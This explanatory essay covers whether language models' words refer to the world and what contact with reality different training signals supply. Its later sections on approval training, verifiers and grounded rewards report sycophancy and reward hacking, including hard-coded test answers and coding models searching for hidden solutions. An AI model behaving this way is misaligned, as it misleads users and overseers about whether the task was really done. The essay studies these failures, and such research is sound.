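Coelho Mollo and Millière first set aside four other things that people call grounding. *Sensorimotor* grounding, Harnad's solution, ties a word to sights and movements, as "football" might be tied to the feel of a kick. *Relational* grounding ties a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". *Communicative* grounding is the common ground between speakers. *Epistemic* grounding links words to a store of knowledge, as in MYCIN, an early medical program that consulted a list of facts and rules about blood infections. All four connect one representation to another, which doesn't explain what makes the stored sights, the other words or the medical rules be about anything.

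Their own answer uses *teleosemantics*, a group of theories that explain what a state is about partly by what it is for. It sets two conditions for a state to be about something. First, the state must carry information about that thing through cause and effect, as smoke carries information about fire. This condition is very easy to meet, because every effect carries information about its causes. It also doesn't explain how a state could be mistaken.

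The second condition is that evolution or learning must have kept the state because it carried that information, which makes carrying it the state's function. For example, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because edge detection helped animals survive. Misrepresenting something means failing at such a function, as these cells do when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

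A language model meets the first condition indirectly. People saw fires and wrote about them, and the model learned from their writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, since the model first learns only to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training that favours the answers people prefer. If raters always prefer the more accurate answer, the internal states that survive this training do so because they carry information that helps the model give true answers. According to the theory, these states then have the function of tracking the world.

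They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation can be more efficient for a model than memorising the descriptions.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor part of training could make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models were already impressive without that training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and ability are separate matters. Simple animals can have states that are about things, and a complicated machine might produce impressive results without having such states.

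But their view has a strange consequence. If a random accident produced a file with exactly the same parameters as a trained chatbot, the two models would give identical answers, but the accidental one's states wouldn't be about anything, because it would have no history.

### Are senses or a body necessary?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to break spoken instructions into steps, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the model, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about. In their 2026 summary of the debate, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider newer robot models more interesting because these learn from images, language and movements together, and training keeps some of their internal states for helping the robot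 succeed.

A model that handles pictures as well as text doesn't necessarily connect the two the way people do, either. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) tested whether ImageBind, a 2023 model that handles text, images and sound, associated sentences more closely with pictures or sounds that fit what the sentences implied. It did so for colour, such as that of coffee with or without milk, and for shape, such as that of an eagle with or without its wings spread, but not for size, orientation or loudness. ImageBind is now old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

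The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that a being could think without any senses. Such a "pure thinker" might think about numbers, logic, or its own existence. If that's possible, a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think. The argument doesn't establish that language models can think, however, and a being that can think about numbers may still be unable to think about physical things such as bears.

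*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) defends the opposite view, that language can refer only because living things are already in contact with the world. A child gets to know cats by seeing, hearing and touching them, and the word "cat" then attaches to that experience, which text does not pass on along with the word.

Cojocariu also argues that a language model's history of selection is second-hand. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so the world selects frogs with good fly detectors. A language model gets its feedback from human raters, and only the raters are in contact with the world. Cojocariu adds that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling", meaning that a model shaped by things in the world doesn't necessarily stay connected to them. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, but a trained model's parameters stay the same whatever happens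 to the things it learned about.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean somewhere deadly, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. It will keep doing so until it trains on text the settlers wrote.

This example illustrates a model being out of date better than it illustrates words failing to refer. If an aunt on Earth wrote to the settlers with the same advice, her word "outside" would still mean outside, which is why the advice would be dangerous. The objection about borrowing is stronger, because the aunt did learn the word through her own contact with the world. That objection is weaker when a program tests the model's code or checks its proofs, because then no human rater decides which answers are good.

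### Does a word need a speaker who means something by it?

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen defend language models in a different way in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They start from *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) retell one of their examples in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* before arguing against them. Lucy first hears of the mathematician Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Gödel actually proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. Even so, she has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because she got the name from people who used it for Peano.

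Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models get their words in the same way, because the text they learn from consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use" rather than bare shapes. On this view, the word "bear" refers to bears when the octopus sends it, however little the octopus knows about them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that a word's history is enough. They think a sentence has meaning only if whoever produced it had the right intentions, and that language models lack them.

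To support the first premise, they imagine Sita saying, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, even though it would be true of the other kind of bat. So her intention determines what she said, since the word's history includes both uses and can't decide between them. The philosopher Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, made a related point about names. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

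The intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require don't have to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it's enough that the animal concept caused her to speak. They argue that a language model has nothing comparable, because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment.

This is true only at the start of the process. As a sentence passes through its layers, the model changes the numbers for each word to reflect the words before it, so "bat" ends up with different numbers after "the cave was home to a" than after "the cricketer dropped the". Coelho Mollo and Millière say that models learn representations that depend on context in this way. These representations could partly do what Sita's two concepts do. They may still fall short of intentions, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye need another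 reason to think so.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but has very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same parameters and give the same answers as a model trained on ours. This suggests that nothing inside a model determines what its words mean. Externalists can agree, because they think a model's history determines what its words mean, and the two models have different histories. But they have to admit that a model's words could mean something completely different even if the model worked in exactly the same way.

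People can still learn things from chatbots, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge. They compare a chatbot's output to an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence and has meaning only because readers give it one. The comparison leaves out that a chatbot produces a sentence like "bats can fly" because people who knew about bats wrote about them, whereas an ant's trail that spelled it would be true only by luck.

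The claim about trust doesn't depend on who is right about this, because people can read a chatbot's sentences as English and record how often they are true.

### The Othello experiment

Researchers can look inside a model to see whether it keeps track of the things its text describes. The best-known experiment used Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20 million computer-generated games, each written as a list of moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

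The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small network that predicts particular information from a model's internal activity. This one predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. At best, it got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when used on an untrained model.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the board information, the team altered its activity partway through its calculation so that it encoded a slightly different board, for example with one disc flipped. If the model used this information, its predictions should then fit the altered board, and they did. Judged against the new board, its predicted moves had an average of about 2.7 errors without the alteration and about 0.1 with it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

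In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler probe could read the board if it looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 study by independent researchers, suggested that the model works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board or particular kinds of moves. So the model tracks the position, but its rules may not be as tidy as the ones people use.

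Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the Othello model a good example of prediction producing states that are about something, but they admit that games are a special case. Othello has exact rules and a fixed set of pieces, and the list of moves contains everything needed to work out the position, whereas a newspaper leaves out most of what happens in a town.

The model also tracks the game as written, which may differ from the game on the table. If a player accidentally knocks over a disc and nobody records it, the model's representation of the board will be wrong for the rest of the game.

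### Maps inside language models

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied a less artificial case in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Meta's Llama 2 models, which are now very old, the names of tens of thousands of places, and trained simple probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For the largest model, the probe explained about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world that weren't in the probe's training data. It did much worse on places within New York City. Other probes recovered dates, such as when historical figures died.

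This is weaker evidence than the Othello result. Writers often mention neighbouring towns together, so even simple counts of which names occur together contain a rough map. Being able to read coordinates from a model also doesn't prove that the model uses them.

Later work tested whether a model uses geographical information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and they found activity representing Texas in the steps between the question and the answer. When they replaced this with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento".

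Even a perfect internal map wouldn't by itself establish reference, because two things can match without one being about the other. Cojocariu gives the example of an AI-generated picture that looks just like a photograph of a cat, although the cat doesn't exist. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that resemblance isn't enough, so they also require the right causes and history.

### Good predictions from bad maps

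A model can predict very well without an accurate picture of what it is predicting. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by training models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave legal turns and found valid routes.

The researchers then tested whether the models had a coherent map. If two taxis reach the same junction by different routes and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both. The models often treated the two taxis differently. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted a model's directions, it included streets that don't exist, some running over others.

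The mistakes mattered as soon as something unexpected happened. One model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds when the team forced it to take a detour at just 1% of turns. Models trained on random journeys had more accurate maps than models trained on efficient ones. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games passed the tests, but one trained on championship games did badly, although both nearly always chose legal moves. Championship games probably include too few strange positions to reveal all the rules.

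In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law of gravity determines. The formula that best described its answers looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned ways to continue an orbit without learning what causes it.

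These models' failures show why a long record of good predictions on familiar routes may be poor evidence about what will happen when a road is closed. But the models were fairly small and narrowly trained, so their failures don't show that today's large models have equally bad maps.

### What must a capable agent know about its world?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve many different goals needs a better map than that. It must have a *world model*, meaning something that predicts what each action will lead to. In Othello, for example, the agent must know how a move would change the discs on the board as well as where they are.

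The proof assumes a simple world with a finite number of possible states. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. It always has at least two possible actions, and the probability that an action will lead to a given result never changes. The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

The theorem concerns agents that can pursue chains of smaller goals, such as "go to the workshop, then pick up the spanner, then find the engineer". Two numbers describe how capable an agent is: *n*, the length of the longest chains it can handle, and δ, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

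Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out what it has learned about the world, without looking inside it. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes. In a simplified version of the method, the robot can press a red button and succeed if the door opens on at most 50 of the next 100 pushes, or press a blue one and succeed if it opens on more than 50. A capable robot will press the blue button. We then repeat the offer with 51, 52 and so on in place of 50. At around 70, the robot will switch to the red button, which shows that it treats the door as opening about 70% of the time. Doing the same for every action in every state recovers the whole world model.

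If the true probability of some result is *p*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the sticky door, where *p* is 0.7, this gives the following limits:

| Longest chain of goals (*n*) | Best possible agent (δ = 0) | At least half as successful (δ = 0.5) | At least a tenth as successful (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20 percentage points | 29 points | 65 points |
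| 101 | 6.5 points | 9.2 points | 20 points |
| 1,001 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points | 6.5 points |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate world model if its goals are long enough. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action may not need one. It has to know which of two levers is more likely to open a door, but not how likely either is to work.

A capable agent can also be ignorant of rare events. If a machine explodes once in every 1,000 uses, even an agent that performs perfectly on chains of 101 goals could be wrong about that probability by up to about 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the true value, so it might act as if the machine never explodes.

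The taxi models don't contradict the theorem, because they were good at only a narrow range of tasks. A taxi model that could also cope with detours and visit places in any order would need a better map.

A capable agent's world model hasn't necessarily been checked. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent and doesn't explain how it became so. A programmer could have copied the robot's habits from another robot. In practice, people find out whether a robot is competent by giving it goals and recording how often it succeeds. The theorem lets them draw a further conclusion from that record but doesn't replace it.

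The theorem doesn't show that the agent will correct its world model either, because the probabilities in the proof never change. If someone oils the door so that it opens on 95% of pushes, the robot may go on acting as if it opens on 70%. The robot would then do worse at some goals, and the theorem might no longer apply to it. Whether it detects the change depends on how its designers built it.

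### Reference doesn't prevent mistakes

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even a model that sometimes makes things up can have states that are about the world, as long as those states have the function of carrying information. They can have that function even if they sometimes perform it badly. So a model can refer to something and be wrong about it, just as Lucy was wrong about Peano.

Suppose a model learned last year that Helen Marsh is the mayor of a small town. Suppose also that, in the model's output, her name refers to her and the town's name refers to the town, and that training kept the relevant internal state because it helped the model give true answers. If she resigns in March, the model's answer becomes false, because it is about that town and that mayor. But her resignation changes nothing inside the model, which will keep naming her as mayor if it has no way to look up the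 news and nobody tells it.

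## What contact with reality does training supply?

Rich Sutton's Verification Principle of 2001 says that an AI can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge. Sutton thinks that learning to imitate text gives a model no ground truth, a view he defended against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. The usual reply is that text records centuries of observation and correction, and that developers no longer train models on text alone.

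### Sutton's case against imitation

Sutton's argument in the interview goes roughly like this:

1. Knowledge of the world lets you predict what will happen, and experience then shows whether you were right.
2. A model that learns from text learns to predict what a person would say.
3. When people later use the model, nothing tells it whether it said the right thing.
4. So it has no ground truth, and what it has learned isn't knowledge of the world.

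Patel objected that, if asked, a model will predict how a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that the model won't be surprised if the user responds differently, meaning that nothing in it will change. Patel replied that learning to predict the next token consists of such changes. But Sutton sees the next token as what the model should say, not what the world does in response.

They are talking about different stages. An unexpected token does change the model's parameters during training, but during use the parameters usually stay the same whatever the user says. Patel also pointed out that models can detect a mistake halfway through a maths problem and start again, but this changes only the text the model is working from.

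When Patel mentioned that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics is different. Working out what follows from assumptions is computation, he said, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This is a large concession, because it means a model can have a real goal and a real standard wherever a proof can be checked.

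They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks children learn a lot by imitation, and described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for one person to work out alone. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. That's true, but nearly everything people ask language models about is knowledge that humans learn from one another.

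In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later granted that predicting what a person would write isn't ground truth. He asks whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero was better, but both could beat any human player, so starting with human games hadn't prevented AlphaGo from improving beyond them.

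By 2026 Sutton was making a narrower claim. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and that ordinary generative AI can only do the first step. He says that systems that can evaluate their results are "capable of true creativity and true discovery", and his examples include AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, and the programming tool Claude Code. The dispute is then less about language models themselves than about what their outputs are compared with.

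| Training signal | What it compares the output with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | The word that somebody wrote | The writer was wrong |
| Approval | A person's opinion, or a program's estimate of it | People like a wrong answer |
| Verifier | A known answer, a set of tests or the rules of proof | A wrong answer passes |
| Resolved forecast | What happened | A bad forecast comes true by luck |
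| Result of an action | A measurement taken afterwards | The measurement leaves out what people wanted |

### Predicting what people wrote

Training on text normally scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This scoring rule is proper, so the model does best on average when its probabilities match how often each token comes next in that context.

The bridge opened in 1931, but suppose 90% of the pages that give a date give 1932 and the rest give 1931. A model that assigns a probability of 90% to 1932 and 10% to 1931 will have an average score of 0.33 on these pages (lower is better). A model that assigns 1% to 1932 and 99% to 1931 will have an average score of 4.15. Training therefore strongly favours the model that repeats the common mistake.

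Still, Sutton's contrast between what people say and what happens is too sharp. A lot of text records what people observed, such as tide tables, match results and laboratory measurements. To predict the next figure in a weather station's log, a model has to predict the weather, even though the figure reaches it as text. This puts the model in contact with reality, though only through testimony.

Text can't supply an observation that nobody has made. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) imagine a model that learned from human thought 5,000 years ago and so explained physical problems in terms of spirits. People got past such explanations by testing them. A model trained today can read about those tests, so this limitation now applies mainly to mistakes that nearly everyone still makes and to questions that nobody has investigated.

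### Learning what people like

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. Asking a person to rate every answer would cost too much, so they usually collect a large set of human preferences once and use it to train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model then scores the answers.

Training on approval can lead to *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found sycophancy in five AI assistants. A likely cause was the preference data, in which people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

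Something similar happened on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later said that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Human approval is a weaker check when people give it before seeing the result. Silver and Sutton distinguish between an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it and a user who reports how the cake tasted. They call the expert's advance opinion "prejudgement". By the same reasoning, a rating of medical advice is much more useful a month after the patient has followed it than a minute after the patient has read it.

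### How a verifier trains a model

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the reward comes from a verifier. Besides proof checkers and tests for code, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists database lookups and the result of a game. A common version of the training works like this:

1. The developer picks a problem, such as a maths question with a known answer.
2. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
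3. The verifier gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average from each mark. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.
6. It repeats this with thousands of other problems.

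The verifier gives each attempt a single mark at the end, which doesn't show which parts of the attempt were good. As Patel points out, an attempt can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and the model learns very little from that one mark. An attempt that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same mark as a perfect one.

If all eight attempts get the same mark, the differences from the average are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is the best argument for starting with imitation. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 34% of the time, but with a one-in-a-million chance it will do so about 0.0008% of the time. A model that began by writing random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof for the verifier to reward.

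### Do the gains carry over?

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares training by verifier with training by approval. Each version started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and was trained with the same learning method on 5,000 prompts. One version answered competition maths problems, and a program compared its answers with the correct ones. Another answered ordinary chat requests, and a reward model scored its replies without seeing a correct answer.

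| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Harder maths (AIME) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Verifier, maths problems | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Approval, chat requests | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training by verifier also improved programming, although the maths problems included almost no code. It improved conversation too, but much less. More surprisingly, training by approval improved maths and programming about as much, except on the hardest maths. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness, presumably because people often prefer correct answers. It's also possible that the original model already had much of the ability and either kind of training brought it out.

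The conversation scores call for some caution because they are based on another language model's comparisons of the replies. The version trained on approval therefore did best on a test that also measured approval. The training runs were short and the models were small, so the results don't establish that approval could replace a proof checker on problems that most people can't judge.

### Passing the test without doing the task

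Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts lists, and a verifier tests the program on three lists. A program that only stores the three correct answers will get the same mark as a real solution, even though it can't sort any other list. A model that writes such a program is *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Training can then make the cheating more common. If a group of eight attempts contains one honest solution, three cheats that pass and four failures, the average mark is 0.5. Each passing attempt scores 0.5 above that average, so training reinforces the three cheats together three times as much as the honest solution. The imbalance may be much greater on hard problems, where honest solutions are rare.

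Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether recent coding models look for answers they are supposed to work out. The 20 tasks were mostly repairs to three large software projects, including Linux, and each model tried each task three times. Gui cut off the internet and removed the later versions of the code containing the solutions, but nearly every model still looked for them. The models typically tried to solve the problem themselves first. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history and then the rest of the computer. They rarely searched on easy problems.

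Gui believes the models learned the habit in earlier training environments where the answers could be found. That's plausible, but the study didn't train any models, so it can't show where the habit came from. Gui may also count some honest work as cheating. The most serious category includes searches of installed packages, but one task was to fix a dependency between software packages, and an engineer doing that might reasonably search them.

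*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited loopholes in tasks that involved using tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that the training encouraged the exploits, but the comparison covers only two models, both now old and from the same family, on one set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of the tasks without exploiting any loopholes, so cheating isn't inevitable in capable models.

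Reward hacking can carry over to new tasks, just as real skill can. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an artificial setting that rewarded cheating, then gave them ordinary programming problems. Cheating became more common in every model. In the worst case, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were confirmed cheats.

A better verifier helps. The developer in the sorting example could test the program on a thousand random lists that the model never sees, so stored answers would fail. But somebody has to anticipate the loophole, and a training run may make millions of attempts at a test that one person wrote in an afternoon.

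### Does progress follow ease of checking?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. Inventing a diet is the opposite, since anyone can do it in a minute but it takes years to find out whether the diet is healthy.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is highly verifiable if it meets five conditions:

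- Everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
- Checking a solution takes only seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, not just marked right or wrong.

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by proposing many solutions, measuring them and building on the best.

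AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming fits the law well. Wei also argues that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. This is weaker evidence because, as Wei acknowledges, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Anyone who looks only at popular benchmarks therefore has no hard-to-verify tasks to compare them with.

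The law also says that AI will solve every task that is easy to verify and possible to solve. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors instantly, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. If AI never finds them, Wei can say that the task wasn't possible. Without an independent way to tell which tasks are possible, no failure could count against this part of the law.

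The results from Yin and colleagues also pose a problem for the law, because a model got much better at maths without anyone verifying its answers. However, maths remained verifiable in principle, and using a verifier gave a small advantage on the hardest problems.

*Beyond hill climbing*, an article in the investment firm publication Air Street Press, describes a limit on how far the law can take science. According to its account of a talk by Google DeepMind's Roberta Raileanu, researchers can search effectively for anything they can measure, but they don't yet know how to measure what makes a discovery good. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but it doesn't measure whether the theorem is important.

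Forecasting doesn't meet Wei's conditions well. Outcomes can take months to arrive, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Yet AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters, partly because developers have found ways to check forecasts more quickly.

### Training on what happened

The main technique is to use past events that happened after the model's training text ends. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used other language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with known answers. One sample question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The forecasting model had to give its best guess and the probability, *q*, that the guess was right.

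The first of three rewards tested gave 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. It made the model more accurate but badly calibrated. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that such rewards should be expected to cause overconfidence because they reward accuracy alone, so a right answer gets the same reward whether the model says it is 51% or 100% sure.

The second reward was a version of the Brier score. A right guess earned 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong guess earned −*q*². If the guess has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

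2*pq* − *q*²

The expected reward is highest, at *p*², when *q* = *p*, so it favors honest reports of confidence. But on a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, an honest report has an expected reward of only 0.0025, barely more than the zero for giving up. With so little to gain from guessing, the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time.

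The third reward was the sum of the first two. On the same hard question, the expected reward for an honest guess rises to 0.0525, 21 times as much. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, became more accurate and stayed just as well calibrated.

The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter model on questions from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on factual knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting. However, more than 40% of the generated questions originally contained their own answers, and training on the uncorrected set made the model worse at forecasting.

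In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search for its own evidence. They used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and had the model forecast most of them on several dates before the outcome. Its Brier score on new events improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they are higher than those for yes/no questions. The trained model was still less accurate than the market. On average, it gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the market did, up from about half before training.

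To see what the model had learned, the researchers swapped the articles found by its trained and untrained versions. Giving the untrained version the trained version's articles improved its score by 0.016. Having the trained version read those same articles improved the score by another 0.058, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities rather than from finding better evidence. Even with no articles, the trained version scored 0.035 better. Contact with outcomes seems to have taught the model more about how confident to be than about where to search.

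A proper scoring rule can also fail if the learning method distorts it. Many versions of the method described earlier divide each group's rewards by how widely they vary. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 70%. Their Brier scores will vary less if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the division gives too much weight to the cases where it happens. Ye and colleagues' formula implies that training will push the forecasts towards about 84% and, once they get there, above 90%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, removing the division produced better probabilities with no significant change in how often the model picked the right answer.

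Training can also reward luck. If something with a 5% chance happens, training rewards whatever reasoning led a model to expect it, however bad. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise. Good reasoning should earn more reward over many events, but outcomes arrive slowly. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on live questions as the answers come in, and whose forecasts generally improved over eight days of training. A model can learn from football matches and share prices in that time, but the effects of a new law take longer to appear.

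### Training on a model's own output

As language models write more of the text on the internet, new models increasingly learn from the output of old ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes research by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that indiscriminate training on such output causes "irreversible defects". The model's output narrows as rare events disappear from it, an effect researchers call *model collapse*.

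Rare facts can disappear when models learn from text written by other models. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 texts, and a model trained on them writes 1,000 new texts that mention the fact at the same average rate. There is a 37% chance that none of the new texts will mention it. If the next model learns only from those texts, the fact is lost permanently. After ten such generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%, even if no model ever made a mistake about it.

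In this example, each generation's texts replace the previous ones. If developers instead keep the original 1,000 texts and add the new ones, the fact can't disappear from the training data, although after ten generations the originals make up only one eleventh of it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports several studies in which keeping real data reduced collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that other researchers think keeping real data only delays collapse.

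*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% of real data makes a fundamental difference to whether models get worse with every generation. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop models from improving as they get more data. These results concern different kinds of harm, so they don't necessarily conflict. Both rely on simplified mathematical models. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers are still working out when these dangers arise in training large language models.

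Learning from its own output doesn't always harm a model. Silver and Sutton describe how AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more, which helped it reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The difference is that a formal proof system checked AlphaProof's work, while nothing in the example of the disappearing fact compared the new texts with anything outside them.

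### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. A health assistant might track a user's sleep, activity and resting heart rate for months and receive a reward when these improve. Silver and Sutton call such signals "grounded rewards" because they come from the environment rather than from someone's opinion of the advice. They argue that an agent that learns only from human opinions can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

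AlphaProof and AlphaZero show how well this can work, but both learned in settings where a computer could immediately supply the result of every action. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind mastered many games and simulations but did not move on to open-ended problems in the real world. They think agents that can use computers, run code and control laboratory equipment are now ready to do so. AlphaProof also supports Patel's side, since it began with human proofs.

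Real results can be hard to interpret. If the user sleeps better in August, the cause may be the assistant's advice or a holiday from work. The assistant never sees how the same user would have slept without the advice, so it could become overconfident, like the employer whose training programme made the interviews look good. An assistant with a million users could randomly assign them different advice and compare the results, though some users might object to the experiment.

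A grounded reward can also be hacked. A drug that slows the heart would improve the user's resting heart rate without making the user fitter. Silver and Sutton propose that a second system should choose and combine the measurements, and adjust them when users are unhappy with the results. People could then correct a bad reward gradually, before it did too much harm. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

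The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees that future AI may learn more like AlphaZero's successors than like today's language models, but strongly disagrees that keeping such an AI obedient or kind to people is straightforward. The proposed method for correcting the AI's reward depends on user satisfaction, which brings back the problem of sycophancy. A health assistant could learn that reassuring users is easier than improving their health, and reassured users wouldn't ask anyone to change the reward.

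Experience can also be slow to gather. Silver and Sutton point out that even if an AI designs a new drug quickly, testing it in trials still takes time. They see this as a possible safety benefit, because it may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

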